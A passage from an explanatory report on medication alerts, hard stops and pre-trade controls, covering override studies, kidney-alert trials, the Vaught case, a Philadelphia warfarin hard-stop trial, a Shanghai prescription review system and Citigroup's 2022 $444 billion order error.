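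Fewer researchers have asked whether the overrides were appropriate. Reviewers judge this by taking a sample of overridden alerts, reading the patients' records and applying criteria agreed beforehand. At Brigham and Women's, two pharmacists independently assessed 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. They judged 81.6% appropriate and agreed with each other 92% of the time.

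Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, then looked for harm and found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all were possible rather than definite injuries, and many were changes on a heart tracing. Still, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, which suggests that the overrides judged inappropriate by the pharmacists' criteria were more dangerous.

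In other studies, reviewers judged a smaller share of overrides appropriate. Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Doctors overrode 82,889 of them, about half appropriately, according to HealthExec's *Study*. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care and drew its sample from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Even so, about two-thirds of their overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reported the lowest share, for alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys.

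| Alerts | Share overridden | Share of reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Five types of medication alert, Boston intensive care | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% |
| Medication alerts, a 793-bed teaching hospital | 73.3% | about 60% |
| Medication alerts, Nanji and colleagues | 53% | about 50% |
| Kidney-related alerts, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |

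These averages combine types of alert with very different results. At the 793-bed hospital, reviewers approved of 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2.2% of overrides of alerts to replace a drug because the patient had poor kidney function.

Clinicians are sometimes right to override kidney alerts. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the Boston units concerned potassium or magnesium, and the researchers considered those clinically insignificant. Others concerned patients whose kidneys were already recovering. Whether an override is appropriate depends on the patient and on how well the hospital has set up the alert, so a figure from one hospital is a poor guide to another.

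### What an override rate leaves out

The Boston figures also show that an override rate alone measures neither fatigue nor error. Doctors there overrode 97% of kidney alerts, mostly because the alerts were poor, and most of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode only 2% of alerts about drugs that are dangerous for elderly patients, but of the 21 overrides reviewed in that group, 18 were inappropriate.

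A low override rate can also be misleading if doctors cancel an order and then place it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many did so, and therefore counted an alert as overridden if the doctor placed an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours. A simple count from the log would have recorded those alerts as successes.

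Fatigue is harder to measure, because doctors who read every alert carefully would still override most of them if most were wrong. In the outpatient kidney study, the 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but those 40 may also have treated many patients with kidney disease and had good reasons to depart from the advice. The review of individual decisions fits that explanation less well, because the most frequent overriders were right slightly less often than their colleagues.

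In Birmingham, doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. Doctors who read the alerts carefully would presumably have overridden the first group less often. Masud and colleagues suggest that some doctors override alerts automatically, but nearly all the alerts may also have been false, however serious the recorded reaction. A hospital could test for alert fatigue by removing the least useful alerts for a random half of its doctors. If those doctors then responded better than their colleagues to the important alerts, which both groups would still receive, fatigue would be the likely reason.

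### Whether alerts improve care

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Most of these positive results came from weaker designs. Fifty of the 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert, or followed it over time, found a benefit, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials. Hospitals tend to introduce an alert when a problem is already getting attention, so prescribing might have improved anyway. Only 12 of the 56 studies allowed for seasonal changes. Eleven of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found some benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care.

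Research on alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, has the same weakness. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials had less favourable results, with some signs of harm.

Newer trials have also been disappointing. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an alert about antipsychotic drugs for people with dementia. These drugs carry serious risks, and doctors should generally try other approaches first. The alert described the risk of death and linked to a handout for carers, which doctors rarely used. If the doctor still prescribed the drug, the software filled in a lower dose and a shorter course.

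The results appeared in the *Journal of the American Geriatrics Society*. Over 19 months, the alert did not significantly reduce prescribing across the 146 clinicians, but it had more effect on those who usually prescribed the drugs most, according to UCLA Health's *Can digital alerts curb antipsychotic prescribing in dementia care?* The trial included only 139 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest overall effect. The result for heavy prescribers is plausible, since they had the most to cut, but it needs to be confirmed in a trial designed around them. The lower default dose may also explain part of the effect on this group.

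A much larger trial in Stockholm covered 65 primary care centres, some of which received alerts about gaps in the care of patients who had, or were at risk of, chronic kidney disease. Among patients overdue for yearly tests, 62% of those at centres with the alerts had a creatinine blood test, which measures kidney function, within 12 months, compared with 65% elsewhere (Créon, 2026, *CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening*). The figures for a urine protein test were 42% and 44%. Neither difference was significant, and the alerts did not clearly improve follow-up tests, diagnosis or treatment either.

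Créon (2026), in *CKD Alert Design May Limit Clinician Action*, calls alert fatigue a plausible explanation, but the team is still analysing how doctors used the system. Creatinine testing ranged from about 27% to 84% between centres, so local routines may matter much more than an extra alert. Testing also depends on patients turning up, which an alert to the doctor can do little to change.

*Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care* (Zheng, Hui and Yang, 2026) describes a Chinese trial of decision-support software with 3,390 patients at 30 centres. According to HealthDay's *Clinical decision support system does not improve CKD outcomes* (2026), the software improved neither doctors' conduct nor patients' health in the first six months. However, kidney specialists had trained the doctors in both groups, so the trial measured only what the software added to that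 training.

### When an alert may do harm

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to usual care with or without an alert. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever anyone who could order treatment opened the record. Anyone who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis stopped seeing the pop-up for 48 hours, but it still appeared for others. The pop-up offered a set of tests and an option to add the injury to the patient's list of problems.

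The alert slightly changed what doctors did. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% without it, and recorded the injury for 70% and 63%. But the share of patients who got worse, needed dialysis or died within two weeks was almost the same, at 21.3% with the alert and 20.9% without it. A manager who checked only whether doctors had recorded the diagnosis would have concluded that care had improved.

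At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients (15.6%) in the alert group died, compared with 33 (8.6%) in the usual care group. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with the alert, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals before either non-teaching hospital began using the alert, which makes the finding harder to dismiss. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the non-teaching group had just 765 patients. The changes in care that they measured did not seem to explain the deaths.

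The finding is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that the alert killed people. Harm is possible because acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. A doctor who feels pressed to act might, for example, order fluids for a patient whose heart cannot cope with them. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later combined 13 studies covering almost 42,000 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths.

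The 2021 trial did not require patients' consent, partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. Many hospitals introduce alerts on the same assumption, without a comparison group. If the alert caused the deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals, a hospital that had simply switched it on would probably never have noticed the harm.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to show fewer alerts. In Birmingham, 70% of allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received before, and in 52% of all alerts the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts by presuming that these patients tolerate the drug. But a record of an earlier dose does not show whether the patient reacted to it. If doctors gave that dose after overriding an alert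 without reading it, the hospital would be treating a careless override as evidence that the drug is safe. Before suppressing these alerts, the hospital should check the records for reactions to the earlier doses.

Suppressing alerts can be worthwhile even if it removes some real ones. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example suppresses 70 of its 100 alerts and loses one of the four that matter. The positive predictive value rises from 4% to 10%. If doctors used to act on 30% of the real alerts, they prevented 1.2 dangerous orders per thousand. With three real alerts left, they would have to act on more than 40% of them to prevent more. The hospital would have to measure whether they do, because it can't tell from the number of alerts removed.

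Software can also sort alerts into tiers and interrupt doctors only for the most serious. The Boston system did something similar for elderly patients. It showed every prescriber the warnings about contraindicated drugs, but showed the milder warnings only to the doctor who first ordered the drug. Doctors accepted almost all of the stronger warnings. However, the hospital did not compare this with a system without tiers, and the researchers thought these alerts might have succeeded because they fitted the patient better than others did. In Birmingham, where most alerts were probably false, doctors responded in almost the same way however serious the recorded reaction was. Tiers therefore need to reflect how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be.

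*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted systems reduce both medication errors and injuries from drugs, but the evidence on injuries was weak for medication alerts in general. The review notes that researchers have mostly studied benefits and harms separately, so the net benefit is difficult to estimate.

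*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a narrower alert than the same team's earlier kidney injury trial. The alert appeared only for patients with a kidney injury who were taking a drug that could make it worse, so the doctor had a specific drug to consider stopping. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that doctors stopped more of these drugs in a trial of more than 5,000 patients. Its headline overstates the result, because only one subgroup of patients had better outcomes.

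Hospitals can also send doctors far fewer alerts by flagging only high-risk patients. *How Lab-Based Risk Flags Help Overcome Clinical Inertia in CKD* (Halpern, 2026) describes a Canadian researcher's study of chronic kidney disease in which flagging about three in ten patients as high risk led doctors to prescribe more of the recommended treatment. The study is only a conference abstract so far, and it also tested quarterly feedback to doctors.

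Well-timed alerts can also help. In a trial of 201 primary care doctors and 1,146 older patients, one group of doctors received a prompt at a first visit to discuss a medicine's risks, and then a reminder to reduce or stop it. They were 40% more likely than doctors giving usual care to cut back at least one risky drug, according to Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications*.

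Similar efforts have failed, though. McKnight's, a trade publication for the care industry, reports a trial of messages about drugs linked to dementia in which clinicians left 85% of their alerts unread. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* concerns prompts that improved adherence to a diabetes guideline by about five percentage points in a two-clinic pilot but had no effect in the full trial. Staff at the pilot clinics had helped refine the prompts and may have been unusually willing to use them.

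A newer idea is to train a machine learning model to hide the alerts that doctors are likely to dismiss. But dismissal is a poor measure of whether an alert was useful. A model trained on doctors' responses at the 793-bed hospital could learn to hide the kidney substitution alerts, which they were nearly always wrong to dismiss. Pharmacists' judgments would be better training data, but they take more work to collect.

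Data on injuries would be better still, but injuries are rare. In the example above, 100,000 orders would produce 400 real alerts and only about 40 injuries, even if doctors ignored every alert. A hospital would see the fall in interruptions within days but might need years to detect a small rise in injuries.

### A routine override after a death

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The doctor had ordered Versed, a brand name for midazolam. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet, but the cabinet was searching by generic name and found no match among Murphey's medicines. She then used the override function, which lets nurses take drugs that are not on the patient's list, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium. That drug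 paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing, and Murphey died the next day.

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide. They argued that she had ignored several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial, and that she should have noticed that vecuronium is a powder while Versed is a liquid. Vaught admitted the mistake but said that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, even to get bags of fluid, and that the hospital had encouraged them to do so while a new records system was causing delays. A hospital witness testified that Vanderbilt had resolved those problems weeks before the death.

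In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The state nursing board had already revoked her licence. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

Vaught's failure to read the vial was a worse error than the override. It would have been a serious lapse however she had obtained the drug, whereas nobody would have questioned the override if the cabinet had dispensed Versed. In court, though, the override became evidence that she had bypassed a safeguard. A jury considering one override and the death that followed has much less reason to think about the thousands of harmless overrides by other nurses at the same cabinets, although those help to show how a careful nurse would have understood the warning.

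Alerts that the user can dismiss give hospitals a poor incentive. An alert that staff rightly dismiss 99 times in 100 protects few patients, but it leaves a record that can count against whoever dismisses it the hundredth time. The hospital that chose the alert may face no similar scrutiny. Some makers of medication cabinets have since introduced searches that require five letters of a drug's name, which is enough to distinguish Versed from vecuronium without another warning.

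## Hard stops in hospitals and on trading desks

A hard stop does not depend on people's attention, so it works even on those who no longer read alerts, but it also takes effect when it is wrong unless somebody steps in. In one hospital trial, a hard stop kept patients from getting drugs they needed. At Citigroup, a typing error reached stock exchanges in 13 countries because there was no hard stop to block it.

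### A trial that ended early

In 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a hard stop on combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. According to Penn Medicine, hospital software warns about thousands of drug interactions, and Strom considered this interaction one of the very few with proven importance.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned anyone who ordered both drugs, as was the usual practice. In the other group, a pop-up window blocked the order. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes the two ways to get past the block (CPOE is computerised physician order entry, the software in which doctors place orders). The prescriber could state that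 the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or could telephone the pharmacist. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop".

The researchers counted a response as desired if the doctor went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert. Doctors gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the hard stop and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, a difference that few alerts produce.

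The researchers nevertheless ended the trial early, in February 2007, because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients. The medical blogger doctorrw describes the delays in *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010). One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, although the hospital's infectious disease specialists had recommended it, and another never received it. Two others waited one and three days for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed. AHRQ's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that the researchers abandoned the warning.

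The researchers might easily have missed the delays. The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that patients in the control group would be at a disadvantage. It later allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored patients for harm, and that monitoring revealed the delays in the hard-stop group. A hospital that had switched on the hard stop without a trial would have had a log of prevented drug interactions and probably no record of the delays.

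### How a sound rule delayed treatment

Most patients on warfarin are better off with a different antibiotic if one will work. But about 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients. Doctors can manage the combination with frequent blood tests, which doctorrw points out are easy to do in a hospital. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* quotes an editorial by David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital, who noted that this antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. Bates judged the delay more dangerous than the interaction for the patients who had to wait for it.

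The hard stop treated all these patients alike because it checked little more than whether the two drugs appeared together. Its designers had foreseen one legitimate reason for prescribing the two together, preventing pneumonia, which doctors could enter on the screen. A doctor treating an existing infection, which is usually more urgent, had to make a telephone call.

The software also blocked whichever drug the doctor ordered second, whether the patient was already taking warfarin or the antibiotic. Which drug was ordered first has nothing to do with which one the patient needs more.

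After the software refused an order, the patient got nothing until somebody acted. Strom thought the delays probably happened because doctors were distracted while prescribing and never made the call. Distraction might let a risky order through a soft stop, but with this hard stop it could leave an infection untreated.

The trial's main measure counted a desired response whenever a doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. A doctor who chose a safer antibiotic and one who forgot about the patient would both meet that standard, and so would a three-day delay. In the control group, a doctor who discussed the risk with the pharmacist, kept both drugs and arranged daily blood tests would count as a failure. The trial is strong evidence that the hard stop changed orders, but it did not measure whether patients were safer.

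If doctors in the hard-stop group had responded like the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have had the desired response instead of 111. By this rough calculation, the hard stop prevented about 85 more orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 orders prevented. It did more good than harm only if avoiding the combination 21 times prevented more harm than one delay caused. That is plausible where several antibiotics would work equally well. It is much less plausible for a patient with a life-threatening infection that the antibiotic in the combination treats best. Such patients could be worse off even if the hard stop reduced harm on average.

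### What other hospitals' hard stops achieved

In 2018 Powers and colleagues at Yale published a review of 32 articles about hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, the two worked about equally well.

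There is reasonable evidence that hard stops change conduct more than soft stops do, but not that they are safer. None of the studies compared how often patients came to harm under each kind of stop. This is a serious gap, because the main danger of a hard stop is that it blocks care somebody needs.

Hard stops are well suited to preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In one of the direct comparisons, a hard stop on unnecessary repeat tests saved significantly more money than a soft stop. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, another review, found that removing the option to order certain tests reduced testing and spending in every study where it was tried.

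Hard stops suit repeat tests because the hospital's records show whether the laboratory has already run the test, and the doctor can read the earlier result. If the software blocks a test by mistake, the doctor can usually fix it with a telephone call. Hospitals still have to choose carefully which repeat tests to block. Repeating a genetic test for the same variant adds almost nothing, but a second potassium test a few hours after the first may show whether a treatment is working.

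Studies in the Yale review also reported fewer blood clots among trauma patients after hospitals introduced hard stops. A hard stop can require doctors to make a decision about clot prevention without dictating the choice, so they can still withhold blood thinners from a patient who is bleeding. This design helps keep doctors from forgetting about clot prevention, with much less risk of blocking the right treatment.

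Some of the failures in the review involved false assurance. One hospital made staff state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note. Documentation did not increase, and users said they avoided the note template because of the hard stop. In another study, the researchers suspected staff of entering incorrect values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In a third, many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced contradictory records.

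Powers and colleagues counted compulsory fields like these as hard stops, although users can get past them on their own by entering something. A hospital that relies on such a field may get worse data without better care. Acceptance of hard stops was higher where hospitals had involved users in the design and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed its success to using hard stops rarely.

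### Three levels of enforcement in Shanghai

A Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders uses both weak and strong interventions. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined its outpatient and emergency prescriptions for 2024. The review software flagged 123,914 of about 2.6 million prescriptions as "irrational", meaning that they broke one of its rules. A flagged prescription counted as intercepted if the hospital never issued it.

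| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The alert level clearly matters, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because the three levels covered different problems. Most dose and quantity errors triggered warnings. The hospital had downgraded alerts about whether a drug suited the diagnosis to reminders, which doctors may have ignored partly because those problems mattered less. Moving a reminder up to the mandatory level would stop more prescriptions, but many of those might be correct.

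Pharmacists played a smaller part than the design suggests. When a pharmacist was online, the software sent them any warning-level prescription for which the doctor had given a reason. If they did not respond within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription. Pharmacists reviewed 1,384 prescriptions in the year, about 1% of those flagged, and ran out of time on 295 of them. When a pharmacist refused, the doctor could still override the refusal by giving a reason.

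The most common error involved mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies. Children aged 3 to 11 should have one spray in each nostril. The prescribing system filled in a dose of two, meaning the adult dose of two sprays per nostril. The review software treated it as the total for both nostrils, which would be correct for a child. A child could therefore receive twice the recommended dose on a prescription the software had approved.

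Until April, the software flagged two to four mometasone doses a month. Pharmacists then noticed the mismatch and corrected the rule, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors had presumably been prescribing the double dose all along, so the hospital had probably been counting thousands of overdoses as rational prescriptions.

Over the year, the spray accounted for 15,113 of the 40,877 interceptions, or 37%. Catching these was useful, but many began with a dose that the hospital's own prescribing system had filled in. The flags continued at more than 1,800 a month from June to December, which suggests that nobody had fixed the cause. A different default dose for young children might have prevented most of them without blocking anything.

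Tang and colleagues report that the system raised the share of rational prescriptions from 95.2% to 96.8%. The lower figure is the share for the same year with the intercepted prescriptions added back, not the share from an earlier period, so any interception would raise the percentage, including one caused by a bad rule. The study did not check the prescriptions that the software had passed. It also measured no patient outcomes, so it does not show whether the interceptions benefited patients.

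### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022 shows what can happen when a firm has many controls but lacks the hard stop it needs. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated the firm's London subsidiary.

On a public holiday in Britain, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's request that the firm sell futures on a world share index. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system, which had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

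The trader then checked the basket's value in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. That price came from an outside data feed, which was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who had expected 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

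At 08:56 the pop-up appeared with 711 warnings and two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The order had triggered London's soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket. But the price feed was still down, so the warning read only that the total "cannot be found". It was also at the bottom of the list, far below the 18 visible lines. The trader overrode all the soft blocks together.

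Hard blocks on individual stocks removed 58 of the orders. A final window then showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK". This window was short and its figure was correct, so the long list in the earlier pop-up cannot fully explain the mistake. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the software may have trained traders over time to dismiss warnings. An incident in November 2020 gives this some support. A trader on the same desk closed a warning that turned out to matter, and told Citi that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

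| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks on individual stocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Still free to trade after automatic suspensions | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader had chosen an algorithm that divides an order into small pieces and sells them over the day, and this limited the damage. As the sales began, the algorithm's own controls suspended most of the orders.

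Staff who should have noticed the error did not. The team that normally watched the firm's own orders was on scheduled leave. The desk covering for it, which usually dealt with clients' orders, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not raise any of them. As the market fell, the covering desk's staff called other desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate team watched for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

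By then the trader had already found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report, expecting a position that would gain from rising share prices, and saw a large and growing one that would lose from them. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, after several attempts. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators later fined it £61.6 million.

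### Why so many checks gave so little protection

The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value, but the part that could still trade was more than 400 times the size of the order the trader had meant to place. The percentage of an order blocked is a poor measure of a control when the size of the error has no upper limit.

The New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and in 2022 it was set at $4 billion. London had no block on the total, only a hard block of $2 billion on the value of each stock. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the stocks passed. A limit on individual orders does not cap the total, so 349 orders that are each within the limit can still add up to an absurdly large basket.

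Several checks also depended on the same data. When the price feed failed, it disabled both the value the trader looked at and the soft limit on the basket. Suppose a firm has four checks that each catch 90% of bad orders. If they fail independently, only one bad order in 10,000 gets past all four. But if all four need a price feed that is down 1% of the time, at least one bad order in 100 gets through, which is about a hundred times as many as the firm would expect if it assumed the checks were independent.

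Other controls had weakened without anyone noticing. During the market turmoil of March 2020, staff raised the price move that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error. In January 2021, the trading business asked technology staff to switch off checks that another system already performed, and a software bug switched off several other controls as well. That May, the firm generated more than a million orders for one stock by mistake. Its monitors raised no alarm because the controls that would have triggered one were off.

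Citigroup's internal auditors had warned of weaknesses on the same trading desk in June 2018, attributing them partly to "over reliance on partially mitigating controls". In 2020 they reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. That November they tested 31 of the desk's controls, found 61% effective, and noted that only three were automated. Such a score weights every control equally and omits controls that have not been installed. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor.

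This is false assurance across a whole institution. Managers could point to a warning, a confirmation window, a suspension system and two monitoring teams, and each may have made the weaknesses of the others seem less urgent.

Both regulators were probably right that a hard block on the basket's total would have stopped the order, but it would have needed a working price. The soft limit on the total had none, although the software calculated $196 billion for the final window a moment later. A hard block would have had to use that calculation or reject any basket it could not value.

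Citigroup introduced a $4 billion hard block in London eleven days after the error. It also cut the limit on a single stock to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. These changes would stop the same mistake, but not a smaller one. An order entered as $580 million instead of $58 million would still be well under $4 billion and would trigger only a soft block. Desks with a hard stop for impossible orders therefore still need a soft stop that people read. For a basket, that might be a single line comparing the order's value with the desk's usual orders.

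### What regulators have found since

The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. Linklaters considers the two decisions more prescriptive than earlier guidance. It thinks regulators now expect hard blocks on the total value of a basket, the value of each stock, the size of an order relative to normal trading volume, and how far the order's price is from the market.

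Citigroup's orders had reached exchanges in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, among other countries. In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls across the European Union as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had such controls but applied and governed them differently, and that their practices were not always robust.

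ESMA (2026) followed this with a non-binding briefing for national regulators on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. It also touches on the use of artificial intelligence in trading.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at a sample of firms that trade with their own money. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists the weaknesses the FCA found, including outdated documents, inconsistent records of testing and uncertainty about who owned each control. Citigroup's forgotten 15% threshold illustrates what can happen when ownership is unclear.

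The FCA required two of the firms to attest to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). An attestation makes someone at the firm answerable, but it is also another record of a duty met, and somebody still has to check it against what the software does. One direct way to check is to send an absurd order through a test copy of the whole system. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems only one at a time, which could not reveal how an error would pass from one to the next.

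### When a hard stop is justified

The choice between a hard stop and a soft stop depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the alert's positive predictive value, *a* the share of real problems that people would correct after a soft stop, *H* the average harm of a real problem that nobody corrects, and *D* the average harm of blocking a correct order. For each alert, changing a soft stop to a hard stop prevents harm of *p*(1 − *a*)*H* and causes harm of (1 − *p*)*D*. The hard stop is better if

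*p*(1 − *a*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

Suppose people correct only 10% of real problems after a soft stop. If blocking a correct order does a tenth as much harm as letting a bad one through, a hard stop is better when more than 10% of its alerts are right. That threshold rises to 53% if the two harms are equal, and to 69% if blocking a correct order does twice as much harm. A more effective soft stop also raises the threshold. If people corrected 80% of real problems instead of 10%, and blocking a correct order still did a tenth as much harm, more than a third of the alerts would have to be right.

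Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but the inequality explains why the same device can suit one rule but not another. Hospitals and trading firms should look for four conditions.

A hard stop is appropriate only when there are almost no legitimate exceptions. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient, which hardly any doctor would have a good reason to do. A $4 billion basket on a desk that hedges in millions is similar. The warfarin combination does not meet this condition, and neither does a ceiling on opioid doses for patients who have taken them for years. An institution can find out how common exceptions are by running the rule silently for a few weeks and having an experienced colleague review every order it would have blocked.

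A hard stop depends on reliable data. The software in Shanghai misread a dose, and Citigroup's had no price. Both faults made a dangerous order look safe, and a hard stop using the same data would have let it through. Designers also have to decide what happens when information is missing. A trading system can reasonably refuse a basket with no price, since the trader can get the price elsewhere, but a hospital can't refuse every drug to an unconscious patient whose allergies nobody knows.

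**Little harm from delay.** An hour's delay is harmless for a repeat genetic test but can be dangerous for an antibiotic. Delay on a trading desk usually costs little, but it can be expensive. In May 2018 Citigroup was moving a client's shares from another bank, which required it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got the first part, for two million shares, into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit, like the stop in Philadelphia, applied regardless of what depended on the order.

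A hard stop should come with a fast route to someone who can lift it. In Philadelphia, that route depended on a busy doctor remembering to call the pharmacist. The software could have alerted the pharmacist as soon as it refused the order. For urgent drugs, a hospital could release the first dose and hold only the second until a pharmacist had reviewed it. The 30-second limit in Shanghai also prevents long delays, but it lets an order through if the pharmacist doesn't respond in time, which is too weak a safeguard for an order that could kill someone.

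A hard stop can also be too easy to override. A limit that traders can raise by themselves is a soft stop, even if the firm lists it as a hard one. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's derivatives traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, and the traders did not know they needed permission.

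Even a well-chosen hard stop needs somebody to follow up the orders it blocks. A hospital can review the overrides of a soft stop, but a mistaken hard stop may mean that a treatment never starts, which no override log will show. A pharmacist could begin each morning by checking a list of blocked orders that nobody has replaced. That list would have included the Philadelphia patient who never received the antibiotic.

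## Pre-set choices that the professional can change

A doctor who disagrees with a default can change it and carry on, so defaults avoid the worst fault of a hard stop. But a default also takes effect when the doctor has not thought about it. A hospital that sets ten tablets as the default quantity for a painkiller will get many prescriptions for ten tablets, and its records will not show which doctors chose that quantity deliberately.

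### Why defaults change what people do

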